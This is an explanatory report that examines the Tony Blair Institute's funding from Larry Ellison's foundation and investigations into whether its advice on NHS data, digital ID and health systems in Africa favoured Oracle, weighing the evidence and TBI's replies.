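# The Tony Blair Institute and Oracle: investigations, criticism and replies

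## The institute, its largest known donor and how the reporting began

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a London-based not-for-profit company that advises governments and publishes policy research. Tony Blair, the British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, established it in December 2016 and chairs it. Its largest known donor is the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle and is its largest shareholder. Oracle sells databases, cloud computing and electronic health records, and its customers include governments and health services. Since 2024 journalists have asked whether TBI's advice on public data and health systems serves Oracle's commercial interests. TBI denies that it does.

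Blair formed TBI from organisations he had started after leaving office, including a charity that advised African governments and a foundation concerned with religion. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018), he gave the new body $8.8 million, and it had a first-year turnover of $34.8 million and a staff of 221. It is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, and Blair is the only member. He takes no salary, and the company's articles forbid one.

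Most think tanks only publish their ideas, but TBI also places staff inside governments to help carry ideas out, and it introduces those governments to companies that can supply the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023) describes a programme called the Tomorrow Partnership as "the broker of relationships between our partner governments and tech innovators". TBI can therefore publish a paper recommending a kind of system, advise a government that is deciding whether to buy one, and know the sellers. TBI presents this combination of roles as its main strength, but it is also why TBI's funding attracts more questions than a think tank's usually does.

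TBI offered technology-related support to 20 per cent of the countries it worked in during 2020 and to 84 per cent in 2022, a rise it attributes to demand from governments. The share fell to 62 per cent in 2023.

Donors pay for the advice that TBI gives many governments. In a profile of Blair for UnHerd, the journalist Tom McTague (2023) found that "government advisory work" brought in $79.4 million of TBI's $81 million turnover in 2021. Governments did not necessarily pay all of that $79.4 million, because TBI has said that donations and partnerships let it do most of its consultancy at no cost to the governments concerned. Ellison's foundation gave $33 million that same year. Only $1.6 million of turnover came from outside advisory work, so if TBI booked the gift as 2021 income, nearly all of it must be included in the advisory figure.

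Oracle has a clear interest in what governments decide. Its core product is software that large organisations use to store and search their records, and it also rents out computing power and storage. In June 2022 it bought Cerner, a supplier of electronic health records, for almost $30 billion, and Ellison announced that he wanted to build a single national database of Americans' health records. McTague reported that Blair endorsed the plan. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to figures from the procurement analysts Tussell, cited in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). Oracle's British clients include the National Health Service (NHS), the tax authority and the benefits department.

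### Money paid and money promised

The September 2025 investigation gives the most detailed count of Ellison's donations. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine* reports that the foundation gave $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged $218 million since. The total is $348 million, or about £257 million, the figure in the headline of Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin's version, *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*.

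US tax filings support the first of those numbers. American private foundations must list their grants in public returns, and Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, which compiles that data, shows grants to TBI of $44.0 million in 2023, $52.5 million in 2024 and $70.0 million in 2025. These dates appear to be a year late, because the spending Kindora shows for 2025, $76.4 million, matches what ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* gives for 2024. If so, the first two grants were made in 2022 and 2023, and with the $33 million of 2021 they add up to $129.5 million, almost exactly what the reporters counted. The $70.0 million would then be a payment made in 2024. If it counts towards the $218 million pledge, the foundation had paid about $199 million in all by the end of that year and still owed about $148 million of the pledge.

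The table compares those grants with TBI's accounts. The 2021 turnover and grant figures come from McTague, and the later grant figures come from Kindora, with the years corrected. The shares are approximate because a foundation and its grantee may record the same money in different years.

| Year | TBI turnover | Average staff | Ellison foundation grant | Grant as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
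| 2021 | $81m | 337 | $33m | 41% |
| 2022 | $121m | 514 | $44m | 36% |
| 2023 | $145.3m | 719 | $52.5m | 36% |
| 2024 | $161.3m | 786 | $70m | 43% |

The Times had published a higher total in July 2024, $375 million in pledges, and nobody has publicly reconciled it with the $348 million. Two items could account for most of the $27 million difference. Impala's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, another database of US filings, lists $25 million for a separate American charity that now trades as the Tony Blair Foundation. The donations also began before 2021, when the later count starts. McTague found a gift of $10 million in 2019, with $20 million more committed. Both explanations are plausible, but The Times, TBI and the foundation have not confirmed either. Totals also depend heavily on when pledges are counted. Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* shows $318.4 million "awarded" to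 six organisations in one year beside a grant to TBI of only $44 million, probably because the larger sum includes payments due in later years.

TBI insists that Ellison is one of many major funders, and it does have others. The Gates Foundation has been its partner in a vaccination programme in Africa. The foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2024) records a $1.3 million grant, committed in October 2024, to help digitise Ethiopia's revenue ministry, and its *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025) records a further $350,000 for Ethiopia's national AI institute. These two grants are evidence that donors with no stake in Oracle also pay TBI to promote digital government, but together they come to less than 3 per cent of what Ellison's foundation gave in 2024 alone.

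The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) states that a diversified funding model strengthens TBI's independence. The trend in the table is awkward by that standard, because TBI's largest known source of funding grew as a share of turnover in 2024. TBI also ran deficits of $2.2 million in 2023 and $4.3 million in 2024, after two years of surplus. Its reserves of $33.1 million at the end of 2024 would replace less than half of one year's grant from Ellison. According to InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that TBI was restructuring, laying off staff and looking for new donors.

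TBI is far larger than any other British think tank in the reporting. Geoghegan and Bulman compared its 2023 turnover with the incomes of Policy Exchange, on the right, and the Institute for Public Policy Research, on the left, each of which took in £4.3 million. At the exchange rate the reporters used for Ellison's donations, TBI's $145.3 million is about £107 million, 25 times as much as either. The comparison is rough because most of TBI's turnover paid for its projects abroad and not for papers on British policy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024) shows that it had projects in 36 countries that year.

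### The formal links and the ringfence

Ellison's foundation is legally separate from Oracle, so its donations are not Oracle's money, but TBI and Oracle do have direct ties. When McTague wrote about TBI in 2023, Awo Ablo was one of its executive vice presidents and sat on Oracle's board. The 2025 investigation found that she by then sat on both boards. Neither McTague nor the later reporters describe how she handles decisions in which the two organisations' interests differ, and one would want to know that before calling the arrangement harmful.

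TBI acknowledges a partnership with Oracle. Their joint programme, Tech for Development, gave Ghana, Rwanda and Senegal free digital systems to build electronic vaccination records. Geoghegan and colleagues reported that one TBI employee has the job of "scaling and managing" the relationship. Blair also has a personal tie to the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds. Times Higher Education's *US tech billionaire unveils University of Oxford scholars scheme* (2023) names him among its fellows.

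TBI responds that it and Oracle are "two separate entities" and that it does not promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said of the funding that there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced".

A ringfenced donation is kept for a stated purpose, apart from other spending. The tax filings fit the claim, since they give the purpose of each recent grant to TBI as "effective governance work in Africa". If TBI keeps to that purpose, Ellison's money does not fund a paper on NHS records, which rules out the crudest version of the accusation, that a donor buys a particular British report.

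The ringfence rules out much less than Macon-Cooney's sentence suggests. Money that covers the work in Africa frees other income for the work in London. TBI gets around two-fifths of its turnover from one man's foundation, so its leaders have a reason to keep him content, whichever account the money sits in. The ringfence also doesn't answer the complaints about the work in Africa, where some former staff say they found themselves promoting Oracle's products. To test the claim, an outsider would need to see which salaries and projects each donation paid for, and TBI's published summaries of its accounts don't show this.

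Ellison's donations did not necessarily change TBI's advice. Blair wanted national identity cards when he was prime minister, long before the large donations, and he now wants digital ones. Ellison may well fund TBI because the two men already agreed about technology. Even then, the donations would have let TBI hire several hundred more staff to promote Blair's views.

### The questions of July 2024

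McTague had raised most of these issues in August 2023. They became more pressing when Labour, Blair's old party, won the July 2024 general election. Within days, TBI held a conference on the future of Britain. Blair used it to urge the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, to embrace AI. The Times then reported the $375 million in pledges and pointed out that Oracle had contracts with the NHS.

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, took up the story in a column that the Taipei Times reprinted. Most of the column concerned Blair's claim, repeated in interviews, that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. Olson traced the figure to a TBI paper built on O*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. TBI's researchers took about 20,000 of these tasks and, because they considered it "intractable" to ask human experts, asked ChatGPT instead. The chatbot sorted the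 tasks, chose the type of AI tool that might perform each one and estimated the time saved. An error at any of these steps carries through to the total. The paper also based its conclusion about British public services on vague descriptions of tasks from American jobs.

Olson called the result unreliable. Her objection is a good one, but it concerns TBI's method and does not establish that the true share is lower. It also has little to do with Oracle, since a think tank with no donors in the industry could have made the same choice.

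In its paper, TBI told the government to invest in AI and upgrade its data systems but did not name a supplier. Olson wondered in her column whether Blair might suggest Oracle to Starmer in private, though she had no evidence that he had. A TBI spokesman replied that "Mr. Blair is not recommending Oracle to the UK Government". Asked whether Ellison's foundation was TBI's biggest donor, he said only that its donation was not the only large one.

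### The investigation of September 2025

Two small newsrooms set out to answer Olson's question: Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit registered in the Netherlands, and Democracy for Sale, a British publication that covers money in politics. They interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. They also used government documents that they obtained under freedom of information law, as well as public records. More than a dozen of the interviewees had worked on advice to governments, across nine countries in the global South.

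The New Statesman published the result on 24 September 2025, and Democracy for Sale and the Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública ran their own versions. Agência Pública and the Latin American journalism centre CLIP also led the coalition that supported the reporting, a project on lobbying by large technology companies. It involved 17 outlets and more than 40 journalists over about nine months, according to *How media organizations collaborated to investigate Big Tech lobby* (Roush, 2025). The reporters therefore began with a subject in mind, as is normal for investigative work. They also depend on donors. Lighthouse Reports gets 89 per cent of its funding from private foundations and assures its readers, much as TBI does, that donors do not influence its work.

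The three versions differ in tone and sometimes in substance. Agência Pública quotes a former senior adviser as saying that TBI's role was to go to developing economies and "sell them Larry Ellison's gear". The two British versions include only a milder remark, attributed to a former senior adviser, that Oracle and TBI are "inseparable" on technology policy. They also say that Oracle did not respond to a request for comment, while Agência Pública says that the company declined to comment.

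Still, 29 people is a substantial number for an organisation of this size, and several describe similar experiences. They are not a random sample, because staff who left unhappy are more likely to talk to a reporter. The articles do not say how many of the 29 still worked at TBI or how the reporters found them. Anonymity also prevents readers from checking what each person could have seen. The government documents are firmer evidence, because officials wrote them at the time and for their own purposes, but they cover only TBI's dealings in Britain. The evidence about its work abroad comes mainly from people's memories.

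The British versions of the reporting state that "there is no suggestion of illegality". The allegation is about influence, and whether a donor's commercial interests have shaped advice that governments take to be impartial.

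## Advice on NHS records and national data

The NHS treats nearly all of the 67 million people in the United Kingdom, and its records go back to 1948. Drug companies want these records because they help find patients for clinical trials and show how treatments work over decades. AI developers want them to train diagnostic tools. Geoghegan and Bulman cite an estimate that the records could be worth up to £10 billion a year.

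Most of that money would go to companies that use the records, whereas Oracle mainly supplies the systems that hold them. It already sells many such systems to the British state. The £1.1 billion that Tussell counted since the start of 2022 is about £300 million a year. Geoghegan and Bulman do not trace any of this income to TBI's advice. But Oracle has a stake in how the government organises its data, because a single national record could bring one supplier a far larger contract than any one hospital could.

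### Four papers in thirteen months

In January 2024 Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed an NHS Data Trust that would share anonymised health data with researchers and biotech companies. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Blair and Hague issue joint biotech plan for health-care revolution* (2024), the NHS would own and control the trust, and private companies would also invest in it. Freeman's *Former political rivals call for sale of NHS data* (2024), in the Independent, described the plan as a sale, although the NHS would have kept control.

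Four months later, Kakkad, Mökander and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a proposal for a National Data Trust in *A New National Purpose*, written for TBI. They argued that research stalls because thousands of organisations each control part of the NHS's data, and that "two radical actions" would help. One was to create a "single front door" where approved researchers could find data, get access and recruit patients for trials. The other was to have a company outside the NHS run it, 70 per cent publicly and 30 per cent privately owned.

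Their case for a separate company was mostly about money and staff. NHS bodies usually cannot carry unspent money into the next year, and public pay scales make it hard to hire data specialists. Industry would invest £100 million to £150 million and might get cheaper access in return, but no investor would have exclusive access.

Geoghegan and Bulman wrongly describe the second action as a call to host all of this data outside the NHS. Kakkad and colleagues wrote that the trust "will not hold the actual data", which would stay with the organisations that control it now. The error matters because a body that only arranges access needs much less storage than a new national database. Technology companies would still have had work, since Kakkad and colleagues expected to need at least £200 million for the existing research platforms, the links between them and the trust's running costs.

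Sir Rory Collins, head of UK Biobank, a research database of half a million volunteers, replied that there was "a simpler solution". Scotland and Wales had already centralised much of their health data within the NHS, and he wanted England to do the same, with secure long-term funding. This is a good objection to creating a company, but it does not support the argument about Oracle. Collins's plan would put more data in one place than TBI's would, and a database seller would presumably prefer that.

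The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era* (August 2024) proposes a digital health record for every citizen, combining data from GPs, hospitals, pharmacies and wearable devices. The paper, which discusses an Oracle product directly, sets out four ways to create the record: build it from scratch, extend the Federated Data Platform that Palantir supplies to the NHS, extend the systems that GPs use, or expand the shared records that already exist in some regions.

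TBI wrote that there were "good reasons for considering" the option of regional records. About half of England's population already had a local record containing most of the necessary data. TBI's examples were a programme built on Graphnet software, with 17 million patients; Patients Know Best, with 18 million; and One London, "operated by Oracle Cerner", with 9 million. But TBI warned that coordinating so many suppliers could be slow and that regional differences could make national projects harder.

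Geoghegan and Bulman reported that TBI had found "good reasons" for building the new records with an existing system run by Oracle. This is misleading. Oracle was one of three suppliers in the example and had the fewest patients. TBI recommended that the health department evaluate all four options and did not choose among them itself.

The quotations about Palantir's platform also leave out context. TBI described extending the platform to direct patient care, for which the NHS had not designed it, as "a controversial option". It then wrote that the platform's progress was slow, partly because of "opposition from data-privacy groups". The reporters end the quotation there, but TBI also blamed slow uptake by hospital trusts and regional health boards. It suggested that the platform might work well for giving the health department anonymised information about the population's health risks.

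The paper does, however, offer some support for the critics' view. TBI wanted the new record to keep some data in a central store, which it considered necessary for training AI models. Palantir's platform does not meet that requirement because it uses data where they are already held. The preference for central storage is stronger evidence of a bias towards Oracle than the phrase "good reasons", but many other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, could also supply such a store.

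Other recommendations in the paper would work against any dominant supplier. TBI wanted a law requiring every seller of health record systems to use common standards and open interfaces, so that data could move between systems. It also suggested buying the central store and the software that runs on it from separate companies. Both measures would reduce vendor lock-in, in which a customer depends on one supplier because switching costs too much.

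TBI thanked more than 60 outside experts for helping with the paper. One worked for Oracle, and others worked for Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, but none was listed as working for Palantir. TBI did not tell readers that its largest known donor was the foundation of Oracle's founder.

Six months later, in February 2025, Blair interviewed Ellison, who appeared on a large screen, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Blair asked what governments should do about AI. Ellison answered that a country must first "unify all of their data" so that an AI model could use it, and cited NHS data as valuable but too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI and The Entrepreneurs Network, another British think tank, published a report on the planned National Data Library. Its foreword describes the country's data infrastructure as "fragmented and unfit for purpose", which Geoghegan and Bulman present as an echo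 of Ellison.

The wording is weak evidence of influence. Eleven outside supporters signed that foreword, including a former science minister and a Google DeepMind executive. TBI had already called NHS data "fragmented and underutilised" in May 2024, nine months before Dubai. Two weeks is also very little time to write a long joint report.

Johnson and Refsum (2025), in *Governing in the Age of AI*, also disagreed with part of Ellison's proposal. They wanted departments to keep their own data and the library to link them securely, and they rejected "a giant data lake". They did not expect health data to be available in the library's first phase. They came closer to Ellison's view in suggesting that the library provide some data sets already linked, because AI models are harder to train on scattered data.

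### Access to ministers and officials

Documents released under freedom of information law show that officials sought TBI's help as well as reading its papers. Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy, contributed to both the May 2024 and February 2025 papers. Less than two months after Labour's election victory, the health department invited her to meet Felix Greaves, the department's head of digital policy. He asked her to help design a very large public consultation on GP data and digital health ID. TBI had recommended a public consultation on health records in its August paper.

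Officials had briefed Greaves to tell Refsum that the department needed to "learn lessons" from earlier schemes. In 2016 the government had abandoned care.data, a plan to collect GP records, after more than a million patients opted out. Refsum later joined a government working group that advised on data and technology for the NHS ten-year plan.

Blair lobbied Peter Kyle, the technology secretary and a former adviser in his government. In a private meeting he told Kyle that AI was "the UK's economic future" and stressed the importance of the National Data Library. He also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and attached "the initial scoping work from TBI".

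Blair's recommendation of the Ellison Institute is the most direct link to Ellison in these documents. He urged a minister to meet a for-profit organisation that his own largest known donor funds. However, none of the passages that Geoghegan and Bulman quote mentions Oracle, and a meeting would not necessarily lead to a contract.

The government replied that it engages with a "wide range of stakeholders". It did so for the National Data Library, consulting more than 200 organisations, including TBI, the Open Data Institute and the Wellcome Trust, according to the OECD. But Kyle's email suggests that he gave TBI more weight than most of them, since he is unlikely to have sent his team scoping work from all 200.

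### Whether the advice served Oracle

Geoghegan and Bulman report that the ten-year plan contained both of TBI's "radical" ideas. The Health Data Research Service that the government is creating does resemble what TBI proposed, as it will be a separate organisation and a single point of access to health data. Wellcome, a medical research charity, is hosting it at first, and the government is providing most of the money. TBI, by contrast, had wanted private investors to own 30 per cent.

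Like TBI, Cathie Sudlow, a doctor and health data researcher, called for a national health data service in England, as Digital Health reported in *UK ‘not maximising the benefits of health data’, says Sudlow review* (2024). England's chief medical officer, the national statistician and a director of NHS England had commissioned the independent review from her. Sudlow (2024), in *Uniting the UK's Health Data*, found that researchers often wait months or years for data because so many organisations control access and interpret the law differently. In their foreword, the officials promised to use her findings to plan "a national health data research service for England", almost the name that the government later chose.

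The reporters treat as suspicious TBI's proposal to link data from the NHS, the benefits department and the tax authority, noting that all three are Oracle customers. TBI wanted to identify the health problems that keep people out of work. Sudlow also wanted to connect health records with earnings data, for much the same reason. Any plan to link the government's largest data sets will probably involve Oracle customers, since Oracle has so many.

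This agreement makes it less likely that TBI invented a problem to suit its donor. But the two may not have reached their views separately, because TBI published first and the field is small. Sudlow was chief scientist of Health Data Research UK, a national research institute. TBI lists Lord O'Shaughnessy under the same institute, and he advised on TBI's August paper and signed the foreword to the National Data Library report.

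The National Data Library has even more supporters. Onward, another British think tank, proposed a "British Library for Data" before Labour adopted the idea. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* counts at least 18 reports and blogs on the subject. Oracle did not win the government's £650,000 contract to design the library's architecture.

By the summer of 2026, the health service had also not settled the decisions that would matter most to Oracle. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), the service's chair, Baroness Blackwood, says of its access point, "We have not built it yet." Its chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, planned to propose a technical design and a commercial model in a business case towards the end of the year. Blackwood also told the committee that the public was rightly uncomfortable with one body controlling a single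 pool of data, and that new technology made such a pool unnecessary.

All of this weakens the claim that TBI repeated what Ellison said in Dubai. It does less to rule out his influence on TBI, because the large donations began in 2021, well before any of the four papers. In 2022, two years before TBI advised the government on health data, Blair recorded a video for Oracle praising a "shared vision" of unified health records "stored in one place". The video is stronger evidence of a common outlook than the word "fragmented", but it doesn't show whether the donations produced that outlook or followed from it.

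The campaign group Keep Our NHS Public (2024) linked TBI's health papers to Oracle soon after they appeared, but it wrongly stated that Oracle itself had donated $375 million. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, objects that TBI wants to "outsource to our buddies" when it should be helping the NHS build its own capacity. The May 2024 paper partly supports her objection, because it treats the necessary reform of the public sector as unrealistic. In August, however, TBI proposed that a unit inside the health department should run the digital health record.

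Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, agrees that the NHS should use its data better, but objects that "what's good for Larry Ellison may not be best for the NHS". This version of the criticism is harder to answer because it applies even if TBI neither named Oracle nor intended to help it.

TBI denies that its work with Oracle determines its advice and says, "The choice of technology provider is solely a government decision." Officials do award the contracts, but before inviting bids they have to decide what to buy, and TBI advises on that decision. A requirement for a central store would rule out some products and favour others, even in a fair competition. To show that its advice is impartial, TBI would need to explain why it prefers certain designs and disclose which of its partners and donors could profit from them.

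### The digital ID dispute

To link records across government, departments need a reliable way to tell which ones belong to the same person. Johnson and Refsum recommended that departments adopt consistent personal identifiers within three to five years. In August 2024 TBI had also praised Estonia, where 98 per cent of citizens have a digital ID.

On 26 September 2025, two days after the New Statesman published its investigation, Starmer announced a national digital ID that people would need to prove their right to work. Opponents connected the plan to Ellison's donations and suggested that Oracle would profit from it. The suspicion was understandable, because Oracle sells databases and hosting, which such a scheme needs. But Geoghegan and Bulman's article does not discuss the national scheme and contains no evidence that anyone had promised Oracle the work.

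In 2006, ten years before he set up TBI, Blair's government passed a law to introduce identity cards, so his support for the policy predates Ellison's money. Ministers chose the Government Digital Service, the state's own technology team, to build the new system. That makes a single large contract for Oracle less likely, but the team could still buy software and hosting from the company. An Oracle contract for the scheme would strengthen the allegation, but it would not establish that TBI's advice had helped Oracle win it.

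## What staff said about selling Oracle's technology abroad

The most serious allegations about Oracle come from more than a dozen former TBI employees who advised governments abroad. Daniel Howden, the director of Lighthouse Reports, summarized their accounts on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. He said TBI used to ask governments what they needed, but started bringing them Oracle products after Ellison's large donations began in 2021. Some of the former staff were afraid to talk because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and only one let the reporters publish his name.

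### Retreats, calls and pitches

By 2023 TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats at TBI's London headquarters. According to Geoghegan and Bulman, Oracle executives sometimes attended, as did Macon-Cooney and Ablo, who came to sit on both boards. Senior TBI staff also visited Oracle's headquarters in Texas, and some former employees recalled earlier "hush-hush" retreats at Ellison's properties in the US. The retreats alone do not show that TBI sold anything, since partners in a joint programme have good reason to meet.

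One former employee said that Oracle staff began booking meetings in TBI employees' calendars to "scope out opportunities". Regular joint calls followed. Another described being pulled into "what felt a lot like tech sales and tech PR".

A second Lighthouse reporter said on the podcast that TBI staff had phoned ministers to arrange meetings for visiting Oracle teams. She said that if a government suggested a competitor, TBI "would shut that down", and that a group of employees who proposed open-source or locally led software got the same response. These are the most damaging claims in the testimony, because an impartial adviser would at least compare the alternatives.

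They are also hard to check. The reporter did not say which countries or products were involved, or how many people described each incident. The rejected alternatives do not appear in the printed articles. Howden also overstated Ellison's funding on the same podcast, calling TBI "almost entirely bankrolled by Larry Ellison" when the foundation's grants come to about two-fifths of its turnover.

One TBI country director told the reporters that ministers would call TBI staff on Sunday evenings. That level of trust could make an introduction from TBI more valuable to Oracle than an ordinary sales visit.

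### Kenya and Ethiopia

Several former staff complained that TBI's work in Kenya, once broad, had shrunk to promoting Oracle. One of them, a former senior employee, said Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches that they spoke sarcastically of "Uncle Larry". This account is second-hand, as none of the articles quotes a Kenyan official.

Oracle itself has provided better evidence. When it announced plans for a data centre in Kenya, it credited TBI on LinkedIn with helping the deal go through, according to the Lighthouse reporter. Oracle had no reason to embarrass its partner, so the announcement supports what former staff said about introductions. The deal may still have been good for Kenya, and governments often ask advisers to help them attract investors.

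The reporters saw a draft AI policy for Ethiopia that TBI was working on in 2020, when the country was close to civil war. It proposed introducing self-driving cars and described Ethiopia's varied terrain as ideal for testing them. One author asked in a comment, "So we're saying test in Ethiopia because of its challenging terrain…?"

The draft shows that TBI's enthusiasm for technology could lead it to make proposals far removed from a country's needs, though the comment shows that someone on the team noticed. It is weak evidence of Ellison's influence, because the quoted passages do not mention Oracle and TBI was working on the draft after the $10 million gift of 2019 but before the donations that the reporters count from 2021. If TBI was already proposing self-driving cars in 2020, the later money cannot be the only reason for its interest in technology.

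### Vendor lock-in and Rwanda's tender

One former employee said that advising governments to use Oracle's cloud services risked "trapping" and "indebting" countries in systems that are "initially free but will start charging in future". These services store a customer's data and run its software on Oracle's machines.

Lock-in of this kind builds up gradually. A ministry with little money accepts a free system, moves its records into it, trains staff to use it and connects other services to it. When the free period ends, the supplier sets a price. To leave, the ministry would have to convert its records, rebuild the connections, retrain its staff and probably run two systems at once for a while. Suppose this would cost $5 million and a competitor charges $1 million a year. Switching would then cost $10 million over five years, so the first supplier could charge almost $2 million a year, nearly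 twice the competitor's price, and still keep the customer.

In 2021 Rwanda issued a public tender for a new database system, saying it faced "a very high cost for support and licensing for Oracle systems" and wanted something affordable. The Lighthouse reporter identified the buyer as the country's revenue authority.

The tender is good evidence that Oracle's products can become a burden to a government with a small budget, but it is not evidence of anything TBI did. The reporters note that TBI has worked in Rwanda for more than 15 years, but they do not report that it recommended the database or had any part in the purchase. The Lighthouse reporter suggested that Oracle had first supplied the database free or at a reduced price, but gave no source. If TBI was pressing Rwanda to stay with Oracle, a public body still announced that it wanted to leave.

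### What became of the free vaccination records

The vaccination systems that Oracle gave African governments are a better test of the lock-in argument because organisations other than TBI have described what happened. In a joint press release with TBI, Oracle (2020) offered countries ten years' free use of a cloud database that would create a health record for each person as they were vaccinated. Ghana and Rwanda would go first, and the partners were in talks with more than thirty other countries. Each country would own its data. Blair called the project "a great test case" for technology that could help digitise whole economies.

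Lindquist (2020) also listed Sierra Leone in *Tony Blair Institute teams with Oracle to fight disease outbreaks in Africa*, an article for Oracle's website, as did Computer Weekly in *Tony Blair Institute and Oracle combine to launch cloud-based vaccine management*. The release on Oracle's website does not mention Sierra Leone, and it is unclear whether the country ever used the system.

Ghana started quickly, registering more than 73,000 people in eight days of a yellow fever campaign, but it chose different software for Covid-19. According to Results for Development's *Using Digital Tools for COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2023), health workers recorded those vaccinations in a module of the "e-tracker". The e-tracker is part of DHIS2, a free, open-source system that Ghana had used for its national health statistics since 2012.

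Oracle's system seems to have disappeared from Ghana's vaccination programme. Digital Square's *Scaling the Use of Digital Tools for Vaccination Planning, Deployment, and Monitoring* (2023), which the Ghana Health Service helped prepare, describes five systems that the country uses for immunisation, none of them Oracle's. It also lists digital vaccination certificates as a gap, although Oracle had promised them in 2020. PATH's *Digital Innovation in Pandemic Control* (2025) reports that the e-tracker has since become Ghana's national electronic immunisation registry.

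Ghana therefore did not become dependent on Oracle for these records, despite the free offer and TBI's support for it. The country already had a working alternative and staff who knew how to use it. This suggests that ministries could turn down the pitches described in the testimony, though it doesn't disprove that testimony.

Senegal used Oracle's system for longer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting SMART About Health Care in Africa* (2022) reports that Senegal had delivered more than 1.5 million Covid-19 vaccine doses by early 2022 and was recording them on Oracle's system. The registration questions also gave the government its first clear sample of underlying illnesses among people over 65. The institute later announced that 100,000 vaccinated people had received health passes. By then, Senegal had built a new health card on top of the vaccination registry. The card is useful to patients,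 but each added service makes the underlying system harder to replace. Under the terms announced in 2020, Oracle could not charge for the system until late 2030, so Senegal would not yet have faced the cost the former employee feared.

For Covid-19, Rwanda used an app and vaccine pass that TBI describes as "homegrown". TBI also says that its staff in the Rwandan and Senegalese ministries helped to design rules for exchanging data between systems, which normally make it easier to change supplier. More recently, TBI's *How Rwanda Is Using Data to Deliver Better Health Care* (2026) describes the institute's help with a national health data centre and with a hospital system that cut average waiting times by 60 per cent. These results are impressive if correct, but the paper does not name Oracle or any other supplier, so readers cannot tell which companies gained from the work.

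### Warnings inside TBI

Marvin Akuagwuagwu, the former employee who gave his name, worked as a data analyst in TBI's Africa Advisory unit in 2022 and 2023, mainly on the delivery of Covid-19 vaccines. He told the reporters that he had warned about unreliable electricity and about cybersecurity when TBI introduced new technology, and that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings. One of the projects used drones to carry vaccines. He objected that TBI was asking countries with hunger and mass unemployment to commit to "fancy projects like using drones and AI". In Agência Pública's version of the story, he adds, "You have to downplay those negative things."

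His account deserves more weight than the anonymous ones because readers know what job he did and when. But he criticises TBI's attitude to technology in general, and his published remarks do not mention Oracle.

Conditions in Ghana suggest warnings like his were reasonable. Results for Development found that vaccination teams there carried paper forms into areas with poor internet connections, and Digital Square reported that health workers lacked money for mobile data. Yet the same health workers preferred tablets to paper registers and said tablets let them vaccinate people faster. Digital records can therefore work in places with weak infrastructure if someone plans for the weaknesses.

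Two employees recalled that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft reports. Editors cut drafts for many reasons, and the reporters do not show what the missing sections contained. If managers did remove warnings, governments received less complete advice than TBI's staff had written.

Many former staff also said the culture changed after Ellison's large donations. Consultants from McKinsey took senior jobs and clashed with colleagues who had worked in humanitarian aid and development. TBI's average staff numbers more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, and growth that fast was likely to cause some conflict whoever funded it. Democracy for Sale has since reported, in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, growing unease among insiders about TBI's chief executive, Catherine Rimmer, during a period of job losses.

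Former staff see the spread of technology projects as part of the same change. The share of TBI's countries receiving support for technology rose from one in five to more than four in five between 2020 and 2022. Ellison's large donations began in those years, but so did Covid-19 vaccination, which gave governments an urgent reason to want digital records. *Rapid assessment of data systems for COVID-19 vaccination* is a survey of 23 countries in the World Health Organization's African region, 22 of which had deployed digital tools. TBI's Africa Vaccines Programme helped governments with vaccination data.

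The fall to 62 per cent in 2023 supports the pandemic explanation, because Ellison's grant grew that year while the emergency was ending. The pandemic could also have created the demand while Ellison's money paid for staff to meet it. Either way, the percentage covers technology from every supplier, so it cannot show whether TBI favoured Oracle.

### Two versions of the story and TBI's replies

The New Statesman and Agência Pública drew on the same interviews but worded some of the findings differently. Democracy for Sale's version, by Geoghegan and colleagues, follows the New Statesman on all the points below.

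| Subject | Geoghegan and Bulman | Agência Pública |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's products | Some staff doubted that these were always in a country's best interests | Some staff had to promote them while knowing that they were not, and that they might cause harm |
| Draft reports | Sections on risks started to disappear | "Higher-ups" removed the sections |
| Kenya | TBI's work shrank to promoting Oracle | The same, and TBI was becoming "a branch of Larry Ellison" |

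The first difference matters most because an adviser who doubts a product may only disagree with colleagues, whereas one who promotes it knowing that it is wrong for the country is deliberately giving bad advice. Agência Pública does not quote anyone admitting to that, so the milder wording is safer to rely on. It describes the source of the remark about "Larry Ellison's gear" as an adviser in the UK, who may not have seen the work abroad firsthand.

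TBI denied that it promotes Oracle's commercial interests. It said it works with the company to support "some of the poorest countries in the world" and is proud to do so. It also said it is impartial when it helps governments adopt technology and takes no part in their procurement from technology companies.

TBI and Oracle are legally separate entities, as TBI says, but they have worked closely enough to develop a product together. In *Digitising Senegal’s health-care system*, TBI says that it joined Oracle "to create and release" the system used in Senegal.

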